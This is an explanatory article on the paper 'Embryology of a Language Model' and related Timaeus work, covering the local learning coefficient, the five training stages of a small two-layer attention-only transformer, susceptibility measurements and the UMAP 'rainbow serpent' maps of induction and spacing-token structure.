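# "Embryology of a Language Model": how Timaeus mapped the development of a small transformer

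## The small model and its five stages of training (2024 to early 2025)

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) is a paper by George Wang, Garrett Baker, Andrew Gordon and Daniel Murfet about how a very small language model develops during training. Its best-known image, the "rainbow serpent", is a long, thin cloud of points. Each point stands for one token (a unit of text such as a word, part of a word, space or symbol) together with the text before it, and its colour shows the token's type. Two points lie close together when the parts of the model respond to them in similar ways. The researchers measure these responses with numbers called susceptibilities.

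All four authors work at Timaeus, a non-profit AI safety research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. The group calls this approach developmental interpretability and hopes the approach will lead to tests that help prevent dangerous capabilities and values from developing.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the model and divided its training into five stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses the same model and stages.

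### Prediction by copying

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on one prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Training changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, also called parameters) a little at each step to lower the average loss.

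A transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses attention heads to move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At each position, a head compares a "query" from that position with a "key" from every position up to that point. It then copies information from the positions whose keys match the query well.

Heads in two different layers can combine into what researchers call an induction circuit, which predicts repeated text by copying. Take a text in which "the cat" occurs early on, and which later reaches "the" again. Treating each word as one token, the circuit works like this:

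1. In the first layer (layer 0), a previous-token head copies information into each position from the position just before it. The position of the first "cat" now carries two facts: the token here is "cat", and the token before it was "the".
2. In the second layer (layer 1), an induction head at the second "the" has a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "the". The first "cat" is such a position.
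3. The induction head copies "cat" from there, which raises the probability of "cat" as the next token.

This circuit needs two layers because the match in step 2 relies on information that only step 1 supplies. It works even if the pair never appeared in training, so it can complete a rare surname as well as "the cat", as long as the pair has already occurred once in the same text.

### The 3-million-parameter model

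Hoogland and colleagues gave their model two layers, the minimum depth for an induction circuit, with eight attention heads in each. They left out the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) that normally follow each attention layer, so the model is an "attention-only" transformer. It has 3,355,016 weights. A one-layer version has 263,680 fewer, so the two attention layers together hold about a sixth of the total. Nearly all the rest are in the tables that turn tokens and positions into lists of numbers and turn the final list back into a prediction.

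The vocabulary is also small, with 5,000 tokens, cut down from the roughly 50,000 of OpenAI's GPT-2. Many ordinary words are therefore split into pieces ("Linux" becomes L, in, ux). The model reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It trained for 50,000 steps on 100 texts of that length per step, or about 5 billion tokens in total. The texts came from a filtered subset of the Pile, a large public collection that includes web pages, computer code, scientific articles and court opinions.

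Training took about six hours on a single A100 graphics processor. Because the run was so short, the group could save a snapshot of the weights every ten steps and train the same design again from other seeds, which changed the random starting weights and the order of the data.

Papers on the model name each head by its layer and its number, both counted from zero. In the main seed, heads 0:1 and 0:4 are the previous-token heads, and heads 1:6 and 1:7 are the induction heads. Head 0:5 mostly attends to the current token.

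### The local learning coefficient

The model's loss falls fairly smoothly, so it is hard to tell from the loss curve when the model changes how it predicts. To find such changes, Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of a network's complexity that Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023).

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Classical statistics mostly deals with "regular" models, in which every setting of the parameters gives a different function. Neural networks are "singular", meaning that one can often change the weights in many ways without changing what the network computes. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how complex the trained network is, and Watanabe's theory provides a replacement.

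Start from weights w* at a local minimum of the loss, a setting that no nearby setting beats. Pick a small threshold ε, and collect all the nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. Call the volume of that set V(ε). As the threshold falls towards zero the volume shrinks, and in the simplest case it shrinks as a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC, though in some cases the exact formula has an extra logarithmic factor. Halving the threshold multiplies the volume by 2^−λ, so Lau and colleagues describe the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

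Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss is w². The settings with loss below ε run from −√ε to √ε, a width of 2 · ε^(1/2). The LLC is the exponent, 1/2, and halving ε leaves 71% of the width. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the width is 2 · ε^(1/4), the LLC is 1/4, and halving ε leaves 84%. The w⁴ loss is flatter near its minimum, so lowering the threshold rules out a smaller share of the settings.

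Steepness alone doesn't change the LLC. A loss of 100w² gives a valley ten times narrower than w², but halving the loss threshold still leaves 71% of the valley's width, so the LLC is still 1/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. If the loss of the 3-million-parameter model curved like w² in every independent direction, its LLC would be half the number of weights, or about 1.7 million. Hoogland and colleagues plot estimates on the order of 100.

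Why expect stages from any of this? Singular learning theory is about Bayesian learning, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as data come in. After n examples, the distribution favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

n · L + λ · log n

where L is the loss in that region and λ its LLC. Suppose region A is simple and region B is more accurate but more complex. The learner prefers B once n · (L_A − L_B) exceeds (λ_B − λ_A) · log n. With few examples A wins. As n grows, the left side outgrows the right and the preference switches to B. A learner of this kind would go through a series of solutions, each more accurate and more complex than the last. Ordinary training adjusts one set of weights by gradient descent, and nobody has shown in general that it follows the Bayesian path. The theory gave the group a reason to look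 at the LLC, and left open what they would find.

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling, because a volume in three million dimensions can't be measured directly. They start from the trained weights and take many small random steps, with one pull towards low loss and another back towards the starting point. They average the rise in loss over these steps and multiply it by nβ, a constant that reflects how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The one-weight example shows why this works. Without the pull back to the start, the average rise for w² is 1/(2nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2; for w⁴ the same procedure gives 1/4. On deep linear networks, where theory gives the true value, the estimates were accurate for models of up to 100 million parameters.

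For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 such random walks of 200 steps at each snapshot they analysed. Computing the full curve took about 200 GPU-hours, roughly thirty times as many as training the model.

The LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss, but a model in the middle of training is almost never at one, because its loss is still falling. The random walks used to estimate the LLC would therefore be expected to drift downhill. A strong enough pull back to the start keeps them in place and makes the estimates stable, but why the estimates should then mean anything is, in the paper's words, "an interesting open problem". *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of volume, calls that pull "ad-hoc" and counts it as an advantage to do without it. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), who used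 the same estimator on the same model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, cannot guarantee that the values are accurate, but they have reason to trust that parts of the model with higher estimates really have higher LLCs. It is therefore safer to interpret the curve's rises and falls than its height.

### Five stages

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training into stages by smoothing the LLC curve and finding its plateaus, the points where its slope against the logarithm of the training step is zero or close to it. Each plateau marks a boundary between two stages, and the procedure gave four boundaries. The result depends on choices such as how much to smooth the curve and how small a slope counts as flat, but once these are fixed, the procedure needs no human judgement.

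| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | pairs of adjacent tokens (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | common longer sequences; use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads; the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | none identified |

The right-hand column comes from separate tests that don't use the LLC. For LM1, the researchers counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data, then compared the model's predictions with those frequencies. The mismatch is smallest around step 900, when the model predicts about as well as any model could from the current token alone. The small vocabulary may have made this first plateau more prominent, because with fewer distinct tokens, each pair appears more often.

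The model starts to use the order of the text in LM2. Setting the numbers that encode position to zero hardly changed the loss for snapshots before step 900, but increased it for later ones. In the same stage, the model becomes much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the pieces of "Linux". The score for this compares these sequences with ordinary text at the same position, so it doesn't reflect general improvement. The heads that will later form the induction circuit also begin to write to and read from the same internal channels during LM2, before the circuit is visible in the model's output or attention patterns.

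The previous-token heads appear in LM3. The test for them measured how much attention each head gives to the token just before the current one, using sequences of random tokens so that familiar phrases could not help. For two heads in layer 0, this attention rises through LM3 and LM4. The other half of the circuit follows in LM4, when two heads in layer 1 begin to attend, at a repeated token, to the place where that token first occurred. At the same time, the model's loss on the 500th token of a text falls further below its loss on the 50th, so the model is getting more out of a long context. One of the paper's samples contains the surname Dursley, split into the tokens D, urs and ley. Over LM3 and LM4, the model gets better at predicting urs and ley once the name has occurred in the text.

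LM5 takes up two thirds of the training run, and the authors found no main change in it. LLC estimates are noisy that late, and in three of the five seeds they trained, LM5 breaks up further. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five. (The 2025 paper uses snapshots slightly past two of these boundaries, at steps 9,000 and 17,500.)

A one-layer model is a useful comparison because it cannot form this kind of induction circuit. The one Hoogland and colleagues trained also matched the bigram frequencies best at step 900, and began to use position at the same step. According to Wang and colleagues, the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model around LM3, when a circuit across two layers should begin to matter.

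LM3 is also unusual because the LLC falls during it. The drop of 1.57 is small on a curve with values around 100, but the stage recurs in every seed. A lower LLC suggests a simpler model, yet new heads form during this stage, and the Bayesian account above leads one to expect complexity to rise as loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may contribute to the drop, but they leave it unexplained.

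The 2024 study by Wang and colleagues may help explain the fall. They computed an LLC for one head at a time by holding all the other weights fixed. Heads with the same function had curves of the same shape over training, and a clustering algorithm given only the curves could group the heads by function. This is decent evidence that the LLC reflects something about what a head does. They then repeated the measurement on text produced by a one-layer model, so that only simple patterns counted. From about LM3, the heads held relatively less information about those patterns. Perhaps the model loses some of the sequences it memorised early as its two layers start to work together, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the fall.

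The LLC curve levels off at about the times when the model's behaviour changes, and the same is true of a second, much smaller transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained on linear regression. The two changes may have a common cause, however, or the change in behaviour may alter the LLC as a side effect. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", leave the causal question to later work, and do not claim that other transformers go through the same stages. Their title also dropped its causal claim between preprint and publication. Wang and colleagues, in the embryology paper, cite the preprint as "Loss landscape degeneracy drives stagewise development in transformers" ("degeneracy" is the freedom to change weights without raising the loss, which a low LLC indicates). The journal version is titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025).

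### Stages and phase transitions

Timaeus had announced itself with a post that centred its research on phase transitions. In the comments, a reader objected that people use the term too loosely, often when they have only seen an S-shaped loss curve, which is flat, then drops quickly, then is flat again. In physics, a phase transition occurs when a different state of a system becomes the one with the lowest energy. The reader suspected that the S-curve that comes with induction heads was unrelated to this. Several parts of a network that are only useful together can produce the same curve, because each improves slowly until the others are in place.

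In a reply, someone from the group's side distinguished Bayesian phase transitions from dynamical ones. In a Bayesian transition, the learner's preference switches from one region of weights to another at a certain number of examples, as with regions A and B. In a dynamical transition, the training path moves from near one critical point of the loss (where the slope is zero) to near another. The respondent conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy size, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

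A "stage" here is a stretch of training between two plateaus in the estimated LLC. One can accept all five stages without believing that either kind of phase transition took place, so they do not settle the dispute. The stages are also not S-curves, since most of their boundaries are hard to see in the language model's loss.

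## How the map is made: susceptibilities and UMAP (April to August 2025)

The LLC curve gives one number for the whole model at each step, so it can't show which heads are changing or for what kind of text. In April 2025, the group's paper *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al.) introduced a finer measurement called a susceptibility, which is how an attention head would respond if one token in one context became slightly more common in the data.

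The word "susceptibility" comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field. In a language model, the small change in the data corresponds to the field, and the expected loss of one component corresponds to the magnetisation.

### From a change in the data to a covariance

The measurement starts from a large number of slightly altered copies of the trained model. These come from the local posterior, a probability distribution over weights w near the trained weights w*:

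p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

Here L(w) is the average loss over the data. The first term favours weights with low loss, and nβ sets how strongly. The second term favours weights close to w*, with strength γ. Estimates of the LLC use the same distribution.

For a component C, such as an attention head, the component loss φ_C(w) is the rise in average loss, L(w) − L(w*), when only the weights of C vary and all others stay at their trained values. Its average over the local posterior reflects how much "slack" the head has, a term from *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026). A small average means that the head's weights can vary without raising the loss much.

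The next step is to make the token y slightly more common after the context x by mixing a share h of this one pair with a share 1 − h of the old data. This slightly changes the average loss, which changes the local posterior and therefore the average of φ_C. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes as h rises from zero, divided by nβ.

It might seem that each token would need a newly trained model, or at least a new round of sampling. In fact neither is necessary. Write ℓ_xy(w) for the loss on the token y in context x. Changing the data multiplies the probability of each weight setting by

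exp(−nβ · h · (ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)))

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Settings that predict the token relatively well become more probable, and the rest become less so. Taking the derivative with respect to h and dividing by nβ gives

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]

The covariance, Cov, of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. Everything in the formula refers to the original data, so the same set of sampled weights can be used for every token.

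Here is an invented example with four sampled weight settings, all equally likely:

| Setting | Component loss φ_C | Token loss relative to average, ℓ_xy − L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two columns average 0.25 and 0.1, and the product of these averages is 0.025. Multiplying the two values in each row gives 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.08, which average 0.0325. The covariance is therefore 0.0325 − 0.025 = 0.0075, and χ = −0.0075.

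Changing the data directly gives the same answer. With nβ = 30 and h = 0.01, the four settings get relative weights of 1, 0.970, 0.970 and 0.942, and the average component loss falls from 0.25 to 0.24775. Dividing the change, −0.00225, by nβ · h = 0.3 gives −0.0075 again.

### Expression and suppression

In the example, changes to the head that hurt the model overall also make this token harder to predict, as one would expect if the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues therefore read a negative susceptibility as "expression", meaning that the head favours the token in this context.

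Reversing the last column to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 changes χ to +0.0075. Damage to the head then coincides with better predictions of the token. "Embryology of a Language Model" interprets this as "suppression", meaning that the head lowers the token's probability, perhaps by raising that of a different token.

The sign of a token's susceptibility can depend on the context. In scientific papers, head 0:0 tends to have a positive susceptibility for "to" as an ordinary English word and a negative one for "to" inside a typesetting command, such as the one that prints an arrow.

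Before looking for patterns, the researchers subtract each head's average susceptibility and rescale the result. The sign then shows whether the head's susceptibility for a token is above or below its average.

Expression and suppression are interpretations of a covariance, and they don't match more familiar measures of what a head does. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation, which sets a head's output to zero and records how much the loss on each token changes. The correlation was negligible for the two heads and two datasets they plotted. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. The weak correlation also means that a negative susceptibility doesn't imply that removing the head would make the token less likely. Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between a head's susceptibilities and its direct effect on the scores of individual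 tokens either.

Suppose one estimates a single head's LLC on the original data, then again with the token slightly more common. The difference divided by the increase in h is approximately χ, up to a constant factor, so a negative susceptibility means that the head's LLC falls as the token becomes more common. The match is approximate partly because the second LLC estimate uses the component loss on the changed data, while the covariance formula uses the component loss on the original data. The approximation also depends on w* being a local minimum of the loss both before and after the data change.

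### The April result: finding the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues first tested susceptibilities on the 3-million-parameter model. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and made a table for each layer, with one row per token and one column for each of the layer's eight heads. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most (PC1), then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation (PC2), and so on. Each direction is a list of coefficients, one per head.

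All the heads in a layer vary together along PC1, which accounts for 95.34% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.14% in layer 1. PC2 accounts for only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it separates the heads by function. Its coefficients are positive for the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in layer 0, and for the two induction heads in layer 1, and negative for all the others.

The tokens at the two ends of PC2 fit this division. Induction patterns, which the model can predict by copying, are common at the negative end, where the induction circuit's heads have relatively low susceptibilities and the other heads have relatively high ones. "Embryology of a Language Model" describes this as the induction circuit expressing these tokens and the rest of the model suppressing them. Word endings are at the positive end, where the circuit's heads have relatively high susceptibilities and the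 other heads have relatively low ones.

PC2 picked out the circuit's heads in all four seeds the group examined, although different heads form it in each. The induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7 in the main seed, but 1:0 in the second and 1:1 and 1:3 in the fourth. PCA receives no information about what the heads do, so this is good evidence that susceptibilities carry information about function. However, the researchers already knew from earlier work which heads formed the circuit, and without that work they could easily have overlooked a direction with 0.39% of the variance. PC3 was less clear. It involves closing brackets and gives positive coefficients to three heads that earlier ablations had linked to bracket matching, but also to other heads.

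To check the numbers further, the group measured each head's response to a 10% shift towards an entire dataset, such as computer code, and compared it with the average of the head's responses to single tokens from that dataset. The theory predicts a slope of 10 between the two. The fitted slope was 9.794, with a correlation of 0.958.

### From susceptibilities to a picture

In August, Wang and colleagues put both layers into one table and drew it as a map. Their procedure had six steps:

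1. Sample 20,000 tokens, each with its context, from each of 13 datasets. These include computer code, web pages, patents, court opinions, mathematics problems and the emails of the energy company Enron.
2. Estimate 16 susceptibilities for each token, one for each attention head. This list is the token's susceptibility vector.
3. Standardise the resulting table of 260,000 rows and 16 columns, so that every column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
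4. Run UMAP on the table, with 45 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1.
5. Colour each point by its type of token.
6. Do the same for snapshots of the model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900.

Step 2 takes most of the computation. The researchers sample weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the same kind of random walk used to estimate the LLC. SGLD is gradient descent on small random batches of texts, with added noise. The noise keeps the weights from settling in one place, and over time they should visit each region roughly in proportion to its probability under the local posterior.

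The settings were nβ = 30, γ = 300, a step size of 0.001 and batches of 16 texts. With this γ, a weight that had no effect on the loss would typically move about 0.06 from its trained value. The researchers ran four separate walks, or chains, and took 100 draws from each. Each head needs its own chains because only that head's weights can change during a walk. In the April study, 16 A100 graphics processors ran for 50 hours each to compute the susceptibilities of single tokens for the final snapshots of the four seeds.

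The worked example takes both averages from the same four settings, but the actual estimator takes the average token loss from separate chains in which all the model's weights move at once. Every head's estimate therefore includes a multiple of the same quantity, the average change in the token's relative loss in those chains. As a result, some of the agreement between a token's 16 susceptibilities comes from the method itself.

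Baker and colleagues call the quality of the sampling their main limitation, because successive draws resemble each other and nobody understands well how the settings affect the results. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), who are outside the group, have since raised a more specific concern in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied LLC estimation in Pythia-1B, which has about 300 times as many weights as the small model. With the standard pull towards w*, SGLD moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, it outweighed the influence of the loss. One therefore can't assume that the sampled weights still describe the trained model, though this doesn't show that the small model's susceptibilities are wrong.

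UMAP turns the table into a picture. It links each point to its nearest neighbours among the 16-number vectors, with stronger links to closer ones. It then arranges the points in two or three dimensions, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. The picture's axes have no units. The number of neighbours controls how much of the surrounding data counts as local, and the minimum distance controls how close together points can sit. Wang and colleagues used three dimensions, so the published serpent is a flat view of a three-dimensional shape.

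### Eight types of token

The colours come from eight types of token, most of which the April study had already used:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word start | a space followed by letters | " The" |
| Word part | letters that don't finish a word | "el" in el, im, inate |
| Word end | letters followed by a space, delimiter or formatting token | "inate" in el, im, inate |
| Induction | the second token of a repeated, uncommon pair | the second "urs" in a text with "Dursley" twice |
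| Spacing | only spaces, tabs, line breaks or similar | a single space |
| Delimiter | brackets and combinations with brackets | ")" |
| Formatting | other marks that structure a text | a full stop |
| Numeric | digits | "123" |

A pair counts as uncommon if the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time. The full definition also excludes pairs that contain certain very common tokens, such as spaces, commas and "the". "The cat" is therefore not strictly an induction pattern, although the paper uses it as an example. The types can overlap, since a repeated word ending may also be an induction token.

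UMAP doesn't use these labels. It places the points by their susceptibilities alone, and the researchers add the colours afterwards.

Wang and colleagues also calculated per-pattern susceptibilities, each head's average susceptibility over all sampled tokens of one type. They plotted these averages throughout training, using about two million tokens. The curves don't depend on UMAP, so they provide a check on what the pictures seem to show.

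### The comparison with embryos

Biologists who study embryos often measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, then use UMAP to draw the cells as a map. Cells with similar gene activity lie close together, and maps of embryos at successive ages show how cell types separate. Wang and colleagues apply this approach to a language model. Each token in its context corresponds to a cell, its susceptibility vector to the cell's gene activity, and each attention head to a gene.

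When the activity of several genes rises and falls together under many conditions, biologists infer that the genes probably share a function. The group applies the same logic to heads that respond together to many tokens. The analogy with biology is looser as a description of growth. Cells are parts of the embryo and divide to form new ones, whereas tokens are pieces of text that researchers use to probe the model, and the model's response to them is what develops.

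Wang and colleagues add a more ambitious conjecture, based on the work of the French mathematician René Thom. In 1972 Thom proposed that the stages of an embryo's development correspond to "catastrophes", points where a gradual change in underlying conditions produces a sudden change of form. For example, the function w⁴ + a · w² has one valley while a is positive. As a falls below zero, the valley splits into two.

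The authors conjecture that when the pattern of susceptibilities changes qualitatively, and the map changes shape with it, the geometry of the loss has changed in some specific way. This is plausible because the loss determines the local posterior and therefore the susceptibilities. But the paper doesn't test the conjecture, and a change in the map's shape isn't evidence of a catastrophe in Thom's sense.

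### Can one trust a UMAP picture?

Biologists disagree about how much UMAP pictures can show. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that the pictures are a poor basis even for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbours in the picture. On average, fewer than 30% of the cells on either list were on both. Distances between groups and the density of points were also unreliable, and clusters could appear or vanish when the number of neighbours changed. They also forced data into the shape of an elephant, which preserved distances about as well as UMAP did.

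Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but disputed the conclusion. They agreed that UMAP distorts distances, but found that on the same three datasets, a cell's neighbours in the UMAP picture correctly predicted its type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% in the elephant picture. They recommend using UMAP pictures to form hypotheses, then checking them in the original data.

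Wang and colleagues acknowledge the faults and similarly restrict their claims to large features that depend on which points are near each other. To rule out false clusters, they redrew the map with neighbour settings from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 (1,000 neighbours with one point in eight kept), and dismissed anything that didn't appear in every version. Varying the minimum distance from 0 to 0.5 made no substantial difference.

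This check helps answer Chari and Pachter's complaint about changing clusters. It can't detect a distortion that UMAP introduces at every setting, so the serpent's length, thickness and gaps need support from the susceptibilities themselves. In the group's later paper *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) call UMAP's role "purely illustrative" and search for clusters in the full susceptibility vectors instead.

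## What the map showed (August 2025)

At the end of training, the map is one long, thin body with a fin of spacing tokens sticking out of its back. Wang and colleagues describe it in anatomical terms. The body has a head (unrelated to attention heads) at one end and a tail at the other, with a back and a belly across its width.

### One response that all the attention heads share

The serpent is long and thin because the 16 attention heads respond to most tokens in much the same way. Their susceptibilities rise together along the first principal component (PC1), which accounts for 95.19% of the variance at the end of training. PC2 accounts for 2.62% and PC3 for 0.58%. These shares seem fairly stable. In 2026, Wang and Murfet resampled weights around the same trained model, with smaller steps and three times as many draws, and got 95.75%, 2.24% and 0.50%.

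UMAP's axes have no meaning, so the researchers had to work out how the principal components run through the picture. They created artificial points along PC1 in the 16-dimensional data and used UMAP to place them on the finished map. These points run from the tail to the head, and points along PC2 run from the belly to the back.

Most attention heads have low susceptibilities for tokens at the tail end and high ones for tokens at the head end. In the paper's terms, the model broadly expresses tokens at the tail end and broadly suppresses those at the head end.

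The paper's text is inconsistent about which tokens these are. In one sentence, word starts lie towards the head and delimiters near the tail, but in a later one, word starts move to the tail and word endings to the head. The figures support the later sentence. Tokens with negative PC1 values lie towards the tail, and word starts make up 30.2% of the most extreme 1% of these tokens. Baker and colleagues had found the same arrangement in April, with word starts and spaces on the negative side of PC1, and word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets on the positive side.

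Baker and colleagues suggest that PC1 reflects how the model has learned to divide text into words. This fits the finished model, but the long shape appeared before the types of token separated along it. At step 900, PC1 already accounted for 98.81% of the variance, while the types were still mixed. Some of the length comes from the estimation method, which adds a multiple of the same quantity to every attention head's value.

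### The coloured bands

Each type of token has its own region of the finished map. Word endings form a blue stripe along the back, and induction patterns form an orange belly that begins around the middle of the body. Numbers form a yellow streak that runs lengthwise near the middle. Spacing tokens are green, and some of them form the fin, which sticks out from the lower back.

These regions have finer structure. The back starts at the tail end with single spaces, then has line breaks, then common words such as "the", "and" and "to", and finally word endings such as "ical" and "ify". ("The" can count as a word ending because this tokenizer often makes the space before a word a separate token.) Elsewhere, capitalised words that open a sentence form one streak, and tabs from code and web pages form another.

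UMAP was not given the labels, so the bands show that the attention heads respond differently to different types of token. Five of the eight types (word starts, spacing, delimiters, formatting and numbers) depend only on the token itself, so bands for these could appear even if the heads' responses had little to do with context. The orange belly is more informative, because whether a token counts as an induction pattern depends on what came before it.

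### Four snapshots of growth

The map looked different earlier in training:

| Step | Body | Types of token | Spacing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | very thin | mixed together | all along the body |
| 9,000 | still thin | mostly scrambled | one group separate from the body |
| 17,500 | thicker | clear bands | group rejoined on its tail side |
| 49,900 | thick | clear bands | fin joined on both sides |

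The per-pattern susceptibilities (averages by type of token) show how the model changed between the pictures. They change rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000, as word starts move towards the tail end and word endings towards the head end. Tokens therefore start to sort along the body's length well before the bands across its width appear.

The researchers chose the four steps because they fall at or just after the ends of stages LM1, LM3, LM4 and LM5. The pictures therefore can't count as an independent discovery of those stages. Two pictures taken thousands of steps apart would look different whether the model had changed suddenly or gradually. There is also no picture from step 6,500, where LM2 ends, so a reader can't tell from the pictures which changes happened in LM2 and which in LM3.

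### Thickening and the induction circuit

Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the body thickened from belly to back as the induction patterns moved away from the other tokens. Thickness in a UMAP picture proves little by itself, so the researchers checked the susceptibilities of the induction tokens alone. PC2's share of the variance among these tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4% over the same period. Other tokens spread out much less along PC2.

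Wang and colleagues call the thickening a direct consequence of the induction circuit's formation. The timing can be compared with older measures of the same circuit. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in the preprint *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked what the heads attend to and how well the model uses a long context. The 2024 study of individual heads by Wang and colleagues also tracked K-composition, which measures how strongly a later head's keys depend on what an earlier head writes:

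K-composition = ‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

The earlier head writes through the matrix W_OV, and the later head uses the matrix W_QK to compare queries and keys. The bars denote the size of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is low if the later head uses little of what the earlier head writes. The score depends only on the weights, so it can rise before the circuit visibly affects attention or predictions.

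| Measure | When it changes |
|---|---|
| K-composition of previous-token and induction heads | gradual rise from about step 2,000, with a sudden change of slope near 8,500 |
| Average susceptibility for induction patterns | slow rise from about step 2,000, becoming rapid before 10,000 |
| Attention of previous-token heads to the previous token | mainly from 6,500 to 17,000 |
| Attention of induction heads to the earlier copy of a token (prefix matching) | mostly from 8,500 to 17,000 |
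| Advantage in loss late in a text | mostly from 8,500 to 17,000 |
| Bands from belly to back on the map | absent at 9,000, obvious at 17,500 |

The susceptibilities start to change at about the same time as K-composition, thousands of steps before prefix matching starts to rise sharply. This is some evidence that the susceptibilities detect the circuit while it is still forming. The picture shows no sign of the circuit this early, since its bands appear only in the period when the older measures also change most.

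However, matching times don't establish the cause. The 2024 study found that another group of heads in the two layers, outside the induction circuit, also begins to work together in LM4. These "multigram" heads help predict common sequences of three or more tokens, including nested brackets. Their K-composition with one another rises during LM4, while their K-composition with the induction heads falls.

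PC2 is more specifically linked to the induction circuit, though less clearly than in April, when Baker and colleagues analysed each layer separately. The August analysis combines the layers, and PC2's coefficients are broadly positive in layer 0 and negative in layer 1. The previous-token and current-token heads still have the largest coefficients in layer 0, and the induction heads have the least negative ones in layer 1. PC2 therefore partly separates the two layers, but it also distinguishes the circuit's heads within each layer. The same pattern appears in all four seeds.

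### Does the circuit "express" induction patterns?

An appendix to Wang and Murfet's 2026 paper qualifies the claim that the induction circuit expresses induction patterns while the rest of the model suppresses them. Before standardisation, the average susceptibilities for these patterns are positive in every attention head, which, taken literally, would mean that even the induction heads suppress the patterns they help to predict.

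The claim is true only in relative terms, because PC2 describes the balance between the circuit and the rest of the model after PC1 has accounted for the response they share. Induction patterns lie towards the head end, where susceptibilities are generally high, and PC2 separates them from the word endings that are also there.

An induction head can have a positive susceptibility for a token it helps to predict, partly because the formula compares the loss on that token with the average loss. If damage to the head raises the loss on a repeated surname by 0.1 but the average loss by 0.2, the surname's loss falls relative to the average, and its susceptibility is positive. "Suppression" is misleading here, because the damage still makes the surname harder to predict.

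A token's position in the text may also contribute. Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities tend to increase with context length, especially for some heads in layer 1. Repeated pairs are more likely late in a text, where there is more earlier text to repeat, so this trend could raise the averages for induction patterns.

### The spacing fin

The induction circuit was already well known, but Wang and colleagues discovered the fin by looking for other large changes in the map.

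About 42,000 of the 260,000 sampled tokens are spacing tokens, and in computer code they are the most common type. From about step 1,000, their average susceptibilities fall in both layers and they begin to move towards the tail end. By step 9,000 one group has split off from the body. It remains separate when the researchers raise UMAP's number of neighbours from 45 to 125, so the gap doesn't depend on that setting.

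The tokens in this group come straight after other spacing tokens. A typical member is a space in the middle of a run of spaces, such as the indentation at the start of a line of code. By step 17,500 the group has rejoined the body on its tail side, where spaces that follow only a few others sit next to ordinary single spaces. By the end of training it has also joined on the side nearer the head, which completes the fin.

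The second connection puzzled the researchers at first, because the neighbouring part of the body contains line breaks. Wang and Murfet later described that side of the fin as runs of spacing tokens that end in a line break. The runs get shorter towards the body, so they lead smoothly into ordinary line breaks.

Run length also orders the rest of the fin, with tokens farther from the body following longer runs of spacing tokens on average. Some tokens at the rim follow hundreds of spacing tokens, and the longest run in the sample has 665. To check this pattern without relying on the map, the researchers averaged the original susceptibilities of spacing tokens preceded by at least n other spacing tokens, for n from 1 to 80. These averages also shift as n increases.

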